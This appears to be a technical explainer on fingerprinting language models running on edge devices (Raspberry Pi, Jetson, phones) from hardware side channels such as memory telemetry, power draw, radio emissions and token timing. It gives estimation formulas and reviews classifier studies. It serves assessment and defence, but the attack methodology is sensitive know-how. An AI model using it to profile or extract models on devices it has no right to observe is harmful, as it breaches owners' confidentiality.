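# Identifying Language Models on Edge Devices from Hardware Traces, and How to Prevent It

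## Background: language models on local devices and the traces they leave

Hardware fingerprinting means identifying the language model a device is running by measuring the device itself. Running a model affects the device's memory use, power draw, chip temperatures, clock speeds and radio noise. An observer records one or more of these, or how quickly the output appears, then compares the measurements with those of known models and picks the closest match. This can work even when the owner has hidden the model's name and files.

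An edge device is a computer that runs the model where people use it, rather than in a data centre. Phones are the most obvious example, but researchers mostly work with the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which add a small graphics processor (GPU). *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) lists health monitoring, offline legal analysis and mental-health companions among the reasons for running models on such hardware, since the user's text can then stay on the device. Suitable models are easy to obtain. Google's openly downloadable Gemma 4 models range from a 2-billion-parameter version that runs on a Raspberry Pi to a 31-billion-parameter version for workstations, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026).

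### From prompt to output

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, is a model with roughly a billion weights that Meta publishes for download. It can run on a Raspberry Pi 5 under llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models locally. Alhalawani and colleagues studied this exact combination, so there are recordings of the hardware traces it leaves.

The program first loads the weights, the numbers that training produced, from storage into memory. Most people run a quantised copy, in which each weight takes fewer bits than in the original. The copy in this example uses a format called Q4_K_M. "Q4" means 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which cuts memory use by roughly 75%, according to KDnuggets' *best small language models on hugging face right now*. The label describes the whole file only approximately. In the copy that Alhalawani and colleagues ran, for example, the final layer had 6-bit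 weights.

The next stage is prefill. The model processes the whole prompt at once, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and produces the first token of its reply. It also fills the KV cache, an area of memory that stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The model then begins decoding, making one complete pass per token. In the example, each pass looks up the latest token, runs through 16 layers of the same design, and turns a list of 2,048 numbers into a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass. The KV cache grows slightly with each pass.

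These steps are visible in measurements. Alhalawani and colleagues placed a magnetic probe under the Pi's processor and recorded one large burst of activity for prefill, then four repeating bursts for decoding, which matches a reply of five tokens. The recording of a single token showed the lookup, the 16 layers and the final scoring step in order. They had fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz (a Pi 5 can run at 2,400) and added a trigger signal to line the recordings up, so an observer without a fixed clock or trigger should expect messier recordings.

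Prefill and decoding also strain different parts of the hardware. During prefill, the device does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it fetches from memory, whereas during decoding it fetches the weights again for each token. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that on phones, computing speed limited prefill and memory speed limited decoding. Neural processing units (NPUs), chips built for this kind of arithmetic, did best at prefill, while ordinary processors did best at decoding. The trace of a single reply may therefore have two quite different parts.

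A hardware trace depends on how a model is run as well as on which model it is, which complicates identification. Raspberry Pi, the company, published figures for the small Gemma 4 E2B model on a Pi 5. Memory use peaked at 1,432 MB under LiteRT-LM and 4,406 MB under llama.cpp, and decoding ran at 9 and 4 tokens per second respectively. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Pi drew 8.66 watts on average while running Qwen2-1.5B on its main processor and 5.97 watts while running it on an attached NPU. Both comparisons change the format of the weights along with the software or the chip, so neither isolates a single cause. Still, the threefold difference in memory use between two ways of running the same model is about what one might naively expect between a 1-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one.

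### Side channels and traces

A side channel is information that leaks through the physical or system effects of a computation rather than through its intended output. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) begins its history of side channels in the 1990s, when researchers could infer smartcards' secret keys from these effects. Such inference is possible because quantities like power consumption depend on both the operations a device executes and the data it processes, as Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues explain in *Kraken* (2026).

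An attacker who only wants to identify the model can often rely on the first of these dependences alone, because models that differ in number of layers, layer width or weight format execute different operations. Recovering the weights or the user's text usually requires the second, which tends to be much weaker.

A trace is a series of measurements of one quantity, recorded while the model runs. The term comes from the study of power consumption, but a trace can also be the total memory in use every few milliseconds, or the arrival times of successive tokens. Readings of memory, processor load, power, temperature and clock speed from the system's own reporting tools are usually called telemetry.

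### What "identifying the model" can mean

Much of the published work on identifying models identifies only the model family, a group of models that share a basic design and differ mainly in size or version. *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues) gives the example of ResNet18 and ResNet50, two image classifiers that have different numbers of layers but belong to one family. Among language models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma are families in the same sense. The possible answers for the example model are listed below, from least to most specific.

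| Level of identity | What the observer can state about the example |
|---|---|
| Family | It is a Llama model, and not a Qwen or a Gemma |
| Size | It is the 1-billion-parameter Llama, and not the 3-billion one |
| Exact version | It is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and not the base model that Meta released beside it |
| Quantisation | It is the Q4_K_M copy, and not an 8-bit or 16-bit one |
| Fine-tuned variant | It is a particular clinic's adaptation of that model |

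More precise identification is probably not always harder. Quantisation sits low in the table, yet it changes how many bytes the device must move for every token, and hardware readings pick up that kind of difference. The base and Instruct versions, by contrast, have the same layers with the same dimensions, so they perform the same operations on different numbers.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, makes the same problem harder. Developers often use LoRA, which changes only a small subset of the weights, as Horvath and colleagues note. If the developer merges those changes into the original file, the adapted model has the same shape as its parent. If the changes stay separate, they add a little computation, which might show up in a trace. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports a test with much more powerful access, in which researchers copied model weights from GPU memory and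 summarised each layer by its mean, spread and share of zeros. A fine-tuned Llama 2 matched the original with a similarity of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. This helped the researchers, who wanted to identify the base model, but it suggests that two fine-tuned variants would be hard to tell apart using coarse statistics, and power and memory traces are even coarser.

### Five observers

An observer's level of access to the device determines what they can measure. The lowest level is that of an unprivileged program, meaning an app or a remote login with ordinary user rights. On a Jetson board, Patwari and colleagues ran the built-in monitoring tool tegrastats in the background without administrator access and read total memory in use, the load on each processor core, the load on the GPU, and temperatures. The tool reports once a second by default, but they requested a reading every millisecond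 and got one about every 1.6 milliseconds. *LLM-FIN*, an attack specifically on language models, also relies on memory readings from this tool. With more effort, an unprivileged program can also monitor the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Gao, Hu and colleagues found that the cache can expose even the text going in and out of a local model.

An administrator can see all of this and more. On the Jetson, according to Patwari and colleagues, administrator rights add the clock frequencies of the GPU and the memory controller, along with readings from the audio and video engines. More importantly, an administrator can normally list the running programs and open the model file, and so doesn't need traces to identify the model. Traces become useful to an administrator when the owner has encrypted the file or sealed the model inside a trusted execution environment, a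 part of the processor that even the operating system cannot read.

A network observer has no access to the device and sees only its traffic, so it can observe a model only when the output is sent to another device, say from a box in the cupboard to a phone in the kitchen. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes what such an observer can use. If the model produces token number i at time tᵢ, the gap before the next token is Δtᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ, and the pattern of gaps depends on the model and the hardware. Encryption hides the words but not the timing and size of each packet. Packet timing reveals the gaps only approximately, because a packet may hold several tokens and because a token produced at tᵢ arrives at tᵢ + l + ε, where l is the network delay and ε is its random jitter.

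Someone nearby with an antenna can pick up radio emissions from the chips. Horvath and colleagues recorded emissions from a desktop RTX 4090 graphics card running the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and could count the generated tokens in the signal. They used a directional antenna and a software-defined radio, a receiver that passes the raw signal to a computer. In the near field, close to the source, the fields fade quickly with distance; in the far field, they travel as radio waves. The boundary is commonly estimated as R = 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 cm across and a wavelength of about 12 cm, R is roughly 1 cm, so antennas at 25 cm and 100 cm would both be well into the far field. However, Horvath and colleagues caution that the chip may not be the part that radiates. If the source were a 30 cm circuit board, R would be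 1.5 metres, and both antennas would have been in the near field.

Someone with physical access to the device has the most options. They can press a probe against the board, as in the Raspberry Pi recordings above, or wire a meter into the power supply. The Jetson Orin Nano's chip lacks the metal lid that covers many processors, and Horvath and colleagues could locate the parts of its GPU with an infrared camera. Someone with this access may also be able to choose the prompts. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) assumes such an attacker, who chooses the inputs and records power or emissions. The same attacker could also disturb the chip so that it makes errors, or read out memory just after cutting the power, but the paper leaves aside these harsher techniques.

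### Three problems that look similar

Answer-based fingerprinting identifies a model from what it writes or does. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMmap, a tool that sends eight chosen prompts to an application and classifies the replies. A hardware observer, by contrast, may never see any of the output.

Model extraction tries to recover a model's architecture or weights, even if the model is private. Fingerprinting only identifies which model on a list of known candidates is running, but if that model is public, the observer can download its architecture and weights.

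Hardware inference from outputs is the reverse problem, in which an observer uses a model's answers to identify the machine that produced them. Different chips and programs round numbers slightly differently, and *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster et al., 2025) and *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) both use these differences to tell GPU types apart.

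### What changes when a model leaves the cloud

Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) state in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 studies, that running models locally reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the attack surface to the device itself. This seems right as a general statement, though they offer it as background and do not measure it. The statement also leaves open how exposed the device is.

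In the cloud, a model's traces can be exposed to other customers. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) considers a server where several tenants share one GPU. NVIDIA's partitioning gives each tenant separate computing units and memory, but the power and temperature readings come from sensors for the whole card, and any tenant can read them without administrator rights. Moving the model to a private device removes the other tenants but not other software, and an app with ordinary rights on a phone or a Jetson is in much the same position as the cloud tenant.

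Edge devices are easier to reach physically than servers in data centres, which have guards and locked cages. Alhalawani and colleagues point out that edge devices often stand in public places with little physical protection. They are also mass-produced, so an attacker can buy the same board and record traces from every candidate model on it before approaching the target. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) adds that a successful attack on one device can carry over to every other device containing the same model.

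A server GPU has its own memory, but on a Jetson the processor and GPU share one pool, so the ordinary figure for memory in use includes the model's weights. Power readings can also be combined. On the Jetson Orin NX in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), the sensor channel for module power gives a single total for processor, GPU, memory and input/output. A total like that helps an observer when the model is the only thing running, which Patwari and colleagues assume because such boards usually serve one application. The assumption suits a camera or a kiosk much better than a phone, where a dozen other apps may be drawing on the same memory and battery.

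## Estimating what a model's design will show in memory, speed and power

A model's hardware trace depends largely on its dimensions, which the publishers of open models release with the weights. Three short formulas turn those dimensions into estimates of how much memory the model takes, how quickly its memory use grows as the text gets longer, and the maximum speed at which it could generate text. Someone checking a device can therefore work out, before measuring anything, which candidate models a trace might distinguish.

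The worked example compares Llama 3.2 1B, the model from the previous section, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) treats both as representative of the models people currently run on edge devices.

### Memory for weights and cache

The first formula gives the memory that the weights occupy:

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Model names give rounded parameter counts. Llama "1B" has 1.24 billion parameters and Qwen "1.5B" has 1.54 billion. A 4-bit copy usually takes about 4.5 bits per weight, because the file also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. At that rate, Llama takes 0.695 GB and Qwen takes 0.868 GB.

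The second formula concerns the KV cache. Each layer of a model has an attention block, which looks back at earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the current token alone. Attention runs in parallel units called heads. A query head compares the current token with a stored "key" for every earlier token, and uses the result to mix the stored "values". The cache holds one key and one value per token for each key-value head, which is where the 2 comes from:

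cache per token in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value

With 16-bit (2-byte) values, this comes to 2 × 16 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 32,768 bytes for Llama and 2 × 28 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 28,672 bytes for Qwen. Qwen is the larger model but has the smaller cache because its 12 query heads share two sets of keys and values, while Llama's 32 share eight. *EdgeProfiler* (Pinnock, Jayakody and colleagues, 2025) does not account for this sharing, known as grouped-query attention. Its cache formula uses the full width of the model, which would overstate Llama's cache fourfold and Qwen's sixfold.

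For some newer models, memory growth must be calculated layer by layer, with a method like the one in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026). *ArchSpace* (2026) describes two such designs. In Qwen3.5, only one layer in four uses full attention and the others keep a fixed-size summary, so the simple formula predicts about four times the real growth. In OLMo3, three layers in four look back at only the latest 4,096 tokens. If the software discards the older entries, memory growth should slow to a quarter of its earlier rate after 4,096 tokens, and an observer might recognise the slowdown.

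### A ceiling on decoding speed

To produce one token, the device has to read all the weights and the cache so far. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second, therefore limits the speed:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For each input token, a model reads only one row of the table that converts tokens to numbers. Both example models, however, also use this table for the final scoring step, which reads all of it. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) shows that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 keeps separate tables for the two steps. About 7% of its weights therefore take up memory but are hardly read during decoding, so its speed ceiling is slightly higher than its memory use suggests.

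The Jetson Orin Nano Super has a 128-bit memory bus, according to Pinnock and colleagues. The bus moves 16 bytes per transfer, so at 6.4 billion transfers per second its bandwidth is about 102 GB/s. The table applies all three formulas to this board.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.24 billion | 1.54 billion |
| Layers | 16 | 28 |
| Width of a layer | 2,048 | 1,536 |
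| Query heads / key-value heads | 32 / 8 | 12 / 2 |
| Head size | 64 | 128 |
| Weights at 4.5 bits | 0.695 GB | 0.868 GB |
| Cache per token | 32,768 bytes | 28,672 bytes |
| Cache at 4,096 tokens | 134 MB | 117 MB |
| Ceiling with an empty cache | 147 tokens/s | 117 tokens/s |
| Ceiling at 4,096 tokens | 123 tokens/s | 103 tokens/s |
| Ceiling at 32,768 tokens | 58 tokens/s | 56 tokens/s |

The two models become harder to tell apart as the text grows, because Llama's cache grows faster. Llama's speed ceiling is 25% higher at the start but only 2% higher at 32,768 tokens, the context length that the Qwen report lists for the 1.5B model. At that length, the memory totals are also close, at 1.77 GB and 1.81 GB.

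Cai and colleagues measured both bandwidth and decoding speed on a Xiaomi 15 phone, so their results can test the third formula. They found a bandwidth of 57–60 GB/s for the main processor, which gives ceilings of 82–86 tokens per second for Llama and 66–69 for Qwen. Their fastest runs reached 70.1 and 53.9, about four-fifths of each ceiling. The formula predicts that Llama will be 1.25 times as fast as Qwen, and it was 1.30 times as fast.

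The formula is much less accurate on a Jetson. In *Efficient Deployment of Lightweight LLMs on Edge Devices*, Liu, Zhang and Shi ran 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5 on the GPU of an Orin NX, which also has about 102 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The 0.5B version took 23 milliseconds per token against a calculated minimum of 5, the 1.5B version 49 against 15, and the 3B version 69 against 30. Smaller models were slower relative to the minimum, as one would expect if launching operations on the GPU adds a fixed delay to every token. The formula still put the three models in the right order.

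Liu and colleagues also conclude that Qwen is more efficient than Google's Gemma at similar sizes, since Gemma-2 2B took 80 milliseconds per token on the same board. Architecture probably explains less of the gap than this suggests, because the two models differ in size. Gemma-2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, counting its large vocabulary table. That is 1.7 times as many as Qwen2.5 1.5B, and it took 1.6 times as long per token.

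### The shape of the power trace

Matrix multiplication dominates both phases of inference. Zou, Roy and colleagues, in *PROFINFER*, built a tool that times each operation inside llama.cpp and tested it on single-board computers. When Llama 3.2 1B ran on the processor, matrix multiplications took more than 97% of the time. The time each one took was proportional to the size of its matrices, except for those that read the cache. Zou and colleagues conclude that decoding speed can be predicted from a model's dimensions, at least when every token uses all the weights.

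The same reasoning predicts a repeating pattern within each token. At 102 GB/s, reading the weights of one layer takes 0.34 milliseconds for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, and the final scoring step takes 1.4 milliseconds for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen. Llama's pass should therefore show 16 pulses followed by a longer burst, and Qwen's should show 28 shorter pulses followed by a similar burst. Telemetry that arrives every 1.6 milliseconds, the rate that Patwari and colleagues got from tegrastats, is too slow to catch single layers, but a magnetic probe is fast enough.

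Models also differ in their smaller operations. Zou and colleagues found that each Qwen2.5 layer performs three additions that Llama 3.2 lacks, one after each of the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values. Gemma-2's attention has six more operations than Llama's. These operations are short, and few observers will see them directly.

Power draw is a weak clue to which model a device is running. Multiplying the speeds that Cai and colleagues report by the energy per token shows that the chip in a OnePlus 15 phone running llama.cpp drew an average of about 5.3 watts while decoding with Llama on its main processor and 5.4 watts with Qwen. On the GPU, the figures were 7.1 and 7.0 watts. A likely reason is that both models keep the same memory system busy, so the larger one draws similar power for longer. Liu and colleagues found a similarly small difference on a Jetson AGX Orin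 in its fastest mode, with 24.7 watts for Llama and 24.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

This doesn't hold everywhere. The Xiaomi 17 has the same chip as the OnePlus 15, yet the same calculation gives 10.7 watts for Llama and 6.2 for Qwen. Models further apart in size also differ more clearly in power. On the AGX Orin, the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 drew 19.2 watts and the 3B version drew 28.0.

Prefill speed is limited mainly by arithmetic. The device performs about two operations per weight for each prompt token, but it usually runs the scoring step only for the last token, so the vocabulary table can be left out of the count. Without it, Llama has 0.97 billion weights and Qwen 1.31 billion, so Llama should process a prompt about 1.35 times as fast. On the GPUs of the four phones that Cai and colleagues tested, it was 1.23 to 1.31 times as fast under llama.cpp. On the Xiaomi 17's main processor, however,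 Qwen was faster, at 417 tokens per second against Llama's 327. Prefill speed seems to depend heavily on how well the software's multiplication routines suit the model's matrices.

As the cache grows during a long reply, the model slows down. When Zou and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B write 450 tokens with 16-bit weights, the time per token rose by 4.5 milliseconds, from a little over 118. Two attention operations that read the cache accounted for 4.3 of those milliseconds. The total rise was almost 4%, although the cache had grown by less than 15 MB, or 0.6% of the size of the weights. A byte of cache evidently took longer to process than a byte of weights, so the ceiling formula understates how much long texts slow a model down.

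### Why the traces of different models overlap

Repeated runs give nearly identical results. On the Xiaomi 17, Qwen's decoding speed under llama.cpp varied by about 1% or less between runs, whichever processor it used. Most of the overlap between models comes from differences in how people run them.

Quantisation is the simplest of these. A Llama 3.2 1B copy at 5.6 bits per weight needs as much memory as Qwen2.5 1.5B at 4.5 bits, and has the same speed limit at the start of a reply. The weight format can also make related models look unrelated. On the main processor of the Orin NX, Liu and colleagues measured 6.8 seconds to the first token for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B with 16-bit weights, and 0.43 seconds for Qwen2.5 1.5B with 8-bit weights. They attributed the gap to architecture, but the weight formats are a more likely cause, because DeepSeek made its 1.5B model by further training a Qwen2.5 model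 with the same layer dimensions.

How well each processor performs depends partly on the runtime, the software that runs the model. Cai and colleagues found NPUs best at prefill and ordinary processors best at decoding, but *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (Li, Qi and Chen, 2026) found the reverse. Part of the disagreement arises because Li and colleagues used llama.cpp, which according to Cai and colleagues leaves the NPU's matrix unit idle. The rest is harder to explain, because both teams ran Llama 3.2 3B under llama.cpp on the same type of Snapdragon chip. Li and colleagues found decoding 1.14 times as fast on the NPU as on the main processor, while Cai and colleagues measured 3.9 tokens per second on the NPU and 17.1 on the main processor. Their settings differed, which may be enough to explain the gap.

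Fixed delays on an NPU can also make a model's size hard to infer from its decoding speed. Cai and colleagues counted about 533 operations per token, and each exchange between the main processor and the NPU took 20 to 30 microseconds. If every operation needs its own exchange, that adds 11 to 16 milliseconds per token however large the matrices are. On the NPU of a Xiaomi 14, llama.cpp decoded both Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B at 13.8 tokens per second. Their prefill speeds still differed, at 42 and 51 tokens per second. The matching decoding speeds deserve some caution, because Cai and colleagues give two different figures for llama.cpp's NPU speed on another phone.

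The same model can produce different memory readings depending on which weights are already in memory and which features are in use. Many programs memory-map the weight file, so the operating system loads each part only when the program first touches it. In *Beyond System Calls*, Kim, Lee and Bahn traced this loading on a Samsung Galaxy S22. When an app reused weights that were still in memory, those parts of the file produced no new loading activity, so a second session can look quite different from the first. Two apps built on the same Gemma-3n model touched about 2.5 GB when answering questions about images and 3.9 GB when transcribing and translating speech.

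Monitoring tools may also count memory-mapped weights as file cache and leave them out of memory in use. This could explain why Liu and colleagues report only 1.20 GB of processor memory for an 8-bit Qwen2.5 3B on the Orin NX, although the weights alone should take about 3.1 GB. On a MacBook, the same model used 11.42 GB.

Many runtimes reserve the whole cache when they start, so measured memory use reflects the longest text the owner allows and hardly changes as the model writes. For Llama 3.2 1B, reserving 4,096 tokens takes 134 MB. Reserving the model's full 131,072 takes 4.3 GB, six times the size of its 4.5-bit weights. Reserved space can also affect speed. On an NPU, Cai and colleagues found that raising the context setting from 16 to 4,096 tokens slowed Llama from 61.6 to 47.0 tokens per second, regardless of how much text it produced. Qwen ran at 43.9 with the 16-token setting, only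 3.1 tokens per second slower than Llama with the 4,096-token setting, while Llama's own two speeds differed by 14.6.

A model with a larger file than another can need less memory when running. Pinnock and colleagues list a 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B with a 776 MB file that needs about 2.01 GB of memory, and a 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 1.5B with a 1.1 GB file that needs about 1.84 GB.

The prompt affects the trace even when everything else stays the same. A longer prompt lengthens prefill and leaves a fuller cache for decoding. It can also widen the difference in battery drain between processors. Li and colleagues reported that moving Llama 3.2 3B entirely to the NPU raised battery drain by 22% with a prompt of about 321 tokens and by 51% with one of about 1,281.

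The effect of heat is harder to judge from the published figures. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, which is known as thermal throttling. Cai and colleagues cooled their phones below 28°C before each experiment and saw no throttling, so their measured speeds are for cool phones. They also lowered clock speeds deliberately, and one reduction in GPU clock speed cut Llama's decoding speed by 22.6%. In their fastest runs on the Xiaomi 15, Qwen was 23% slower than Llama. A hot phone running Llama could therefore generate text at about the same speed as a cool phone running Qwen. Power settings can affect speed even more. On the AGX Orin, switching from the fastest mode to a low-power mode slowed DeepSeek-R1 1.5B from 37 to 114 milliseconds per token and cut power from 25.1 to 6.2 watts.

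### Two models that look alike, and one that looks like two

Suppose a museum kiosk answers short questions using either Qwen2.5 3B or Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the dimensions of both. Each has 36 layers of width 2,048, feed-forward blocks of width 11,008 and about 3.1 billion parameters. At 4.5 bits per weight, the weights take 1.74 GB for Qwen and 1.73 GB for SmolLM3, and on the 102 GB/s Jetson both can generate at most 59 tokens per second.

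Qwen has two key-value heads and SmolLM3 has four, so Qwen's cache grows by 36,864 bytes per token and SmolLM3's by 73,728. After a 500-token exchange, the difference is 18 MB, about 1% of the memory in use, which an observer would struggle to see. At 32,768 tokens, total memory in use would be 2.9 GB for Qwen and 4.1 GB for SmolLM3, and their maximum generation speeds would be 35 and 25 tokens per second. If the kiosk accepts very long documents, an observer who can submit one could easily tell the two models apart. An observer with a fast probe might not need a long document, because Qwen's larger vocabulary makes its final scoring step take about 18% longer.

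The opposite case is two OnePlus 15 phones running Qwen2.5 1.5B with 4-bit weights, one using llama.cpp on the main processor and the other using MNN, Alibaba's runtime, on the NPU. Each phone processes a 256-token prompt and generates a 256-token reply. The table shows their traces, calculated from Cai and colleagues' measurements.

| | llama.cpp on main processor | MNN on NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill time | 0.85 s | 0.37 s |
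| Chip power during prefill | 4.5 W | 5.7 W |
| Decoding time | 4.6 s | 24.9 s |
| Chip power during decoding | 5.4 W | 2.6 W |

When decoding begins, the first phone's power rises slightly, while the second phone's drops by half. The first phone finishes the reply within six seconds, and the second takes more than four times as long. The three formulas give an observer no reason to match these two traces, and a classifier trained only on the first phone would probably classify the second phone's model as a larger one.

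## Testing identification from memory and processor-usage readings

The dimensions of models suggest which ones should look different on a given device. To test whether an observer could tell them apart, an assessor has to record hardware traces from the device and count how often a classifier picks the right model. Memory and processor-usage readings are a sensible place to start because, on many boards, any program with ordinary user rights can collect them unless the owner has restricted access.

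### Recording, training and testing

The procedure is much the same for every kind of trace. The assessor lists the models the device might be running, runs each one many times on another device of the same type, and records a labelled trace of each run. An observer would build the same kind of collection.

The recordings should cover the different ways people run each model. If every Llama trace comes from a 4-bit copy under llama.cpp and every Qwen trace from an 8-bit copy under another runtime, the classifier may learn to recognise only the runtime. Prompts need to vary too, because the length of the reply can affect a trace more than the model does. In tests for *PAGE404* (2026), a study of a server chip, Google's Gemma 3 1B took 1.3 seconds to write 9 tokens and about 40 seconds to write 128.

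Two boards of the same type may also have different settings. The Jetson Orin NX and Orin Nano reserve some memory at start-up for firmware and special-purpose hardware, and NVIDIA says owners can switch off some of these reservations. The assessor should therefore match the target's settings as well as its hardware.

A trace may contain thousands of readings, so the next step is to summarise them as features, the numbers that the classifier compares. Typical features are the average, the peak, the spread and how regularly a pattern repeats. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used features of this kind for a related problem, recognising when someone is training a model on a GPU. It sampled nine measurements, including memory in use, only once a second.

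Memory readings can cover one program or the whole device. *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (2025) measured the peak physical memory of the model's own process, which excludes memory used by other programs. But many systems hide other users' processes, so an observer often has only the device-wide total. An assessor can record both to see how much of the total comes from the model.

Most of the studies below used a random forest, a classifier made of a few hundred decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether peak memory exceeded 900 MB. Training builds each tree from a random part of the data, and the forest returns the most common answer among the trees.

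The assessor trains the classifier on some of the traces and tests it on the rest. Accuracy is the share of test traces that get the right label, and it means little without the score for guessing, which is 12.5% when there are eight equally common answers. A confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones, shows which models the classifier mixes up. For a single model, precision is the share of traces with its label that really belong to it, and recall is the share of its traces that receive its label. Some studies combine the two:

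F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Traces from the same afternoon can share accidental features, such as a background update. Testing on whole recording sessions kept out of the training data is safer, and testing on a second board is safer still.

### Image models on Jetson boards

Patwari and colleagues introduced this approach on Jetson boards in 2022. They worked with image classifiers and wanted to identify a model's family because knowing it helps an attacker craft images that fool the model. Their main board was a Jetson Nano, whose CPU and GPU share 4 GB of memory, so the total memory use that tegrastats reports includes the model's.

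The test covered eight model families, including ResNet, VGG and MobileNet. In each run, a program loaded a picture and a model, then classified the picture. The researchers recorded 400 runs per family, 3,200 in total, and used 80% of the traces for training and 20% for testing. The test was closed-world, meaning the running model always belonged to one of the known families.

From each trace they kept the middle eight seconds, about 5,000 readings, and rescaled them:

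scaled reading = (reading − lowest reading) ÷ (highest reading − lowest reading)

The team rescaled each trace so that its lowest reading became 0 and its highest became 1. This removes the operating system's baseline memory use, which can vary between runs, and keeps the shape of the trace. The team then trained a random forest variant for time series on memory use, processor load and GPU load. They left out temperature because a chip still warm from one run would distort the readings in the next.

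The classifier identified the correct family for 99% of the 640 test traces, but it needed several seconds of data. Accuracy was much lower with recordings under three seconds. At 1.5 seconds, the classifier labelled most ResNets as DenseNets and often mixed up the smaller families.

A second test used eight models absent from the training data. For example, the classifier had trained on ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet152, and was tested on ResNet34 and ResNet101. It classified 87.2% of 500 traces correctly. All eight models came from families in the training data, so the result is evidence that models in the same family share a memory pattern, but the classifier remains untested on an entirely new family. With only eight models, each supplying 50 or 100 traces, getting every trace from one model wrong would lower accuracy by 10 or 20 percentage points.

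The team repeated the experiment on two faster boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the TX2. The table shows the accuracy with different readings for models that were in the training data ("known") and models that were not ("unseen").

| Readings | Nano, known | Xavier NX, known | TX2, known | Xavier NX, unseen | TX2, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, processor and GPU | 99% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 79.8% | 95.6% |
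| Memory only | 98.3% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 76.8% | 88.8% |
| GPU load only | 94.2% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 79.0% | 60.6% |
| Processor load only | 89.2% | 83.2% | 90.8% | 65.2% | 89.6% |

For known models, memory alone did about as well as all three readings together. Patwari and colleagues also describe memory as the most important reading for unseen models, but the results from the other two boards only partly support this. GPU load alone did slightly better than memory alone on the Xavier NX, and processor load alone did slightly better than memory alone on the TX2.

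The best combination for unseen models also differed by board. It was memory and processor load on the Nano (89.8%), memory and GPU load on the Xavier NX (86.6%), and all three readings on the TX2. A real observer would have to choose a combination before seeing the results, so the scores with all three readings, which range from 79.8% to 95.6%, are a fairer guide than the best score on each board.

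Patwari and colleagues recorded new traces and trained a new classifier for each board. Their results therefore show that the method works on several types of Jetson, but not whether a classifier trained on one type would work on another. They also say that training and testing took place on the attacker's own device, so the 99% figure probably doesn't reflect differences between individual Nanos.

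The researchers trained another classifier for models running under TensorFlow instead of PyTorch, which the main experiment used. It scored 99.1% on known models and 94.0% on unseen ones. It had fewer model families to choose from, partly because VGG and the larger ResNets ran out of memory. The 94.0% is also probably too high, because the researchers list DenseNet201 among both the training models and the unseen ones.

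### Interference from a second program

In all these tests, the image model was the only application running. Patwari and colleagues then added a program that repeatedly encrypted and decrypted a block of data, which made memory use fluctuate, and tested the classifier they had trained without it. With a 10 MB block, accuracy on known models was 86.4%. It fell to 42.6% with 50 MB and to 16.9% with 100 MB, not far above guessing. On unseen models, it fell from 69.6% to 21.4%.

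The classifier could still recognise AlexNet and VGG with the 50 MB block. Their weight files are among the largest in the test, at about 244 MB for AlexNet and more than 500 MB for VGG, compared with about 14 MB for a MobileNet. Whether a fingerprint survives interference seems to depend on the model's size relative to the disturbance. Language models are much larger than most of these image models. The 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B in the earlier example differ by 173 MB, so a 10 MB swing should hardly affect telling them apart, but a 100 MB swing might.

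Patwari and colleagues consider the 100 MB case unlikely in practice because the second program would also slow the image model down. If it did occur, an observer who knew about the second program could record the candidate models with it running and train on those traces. The 16.9% accuracy comes from a classifier without that training, so an owner can't rely on a busy device to keep accuracy that low.

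### LLM-FIN and the move to language models

*LLM-FIN*, which appeared at an IEEE conference in April 2024, applied the approach to language models on edge devices. It used patterns of memory use, which are one of the few kinds of data available in a secured edge environment, according to its abstract. A classifier trained on labelled examples assigned known language models to their families with over 95% accuracy. The method also accurately identified previously unseen models, according to the abstract.

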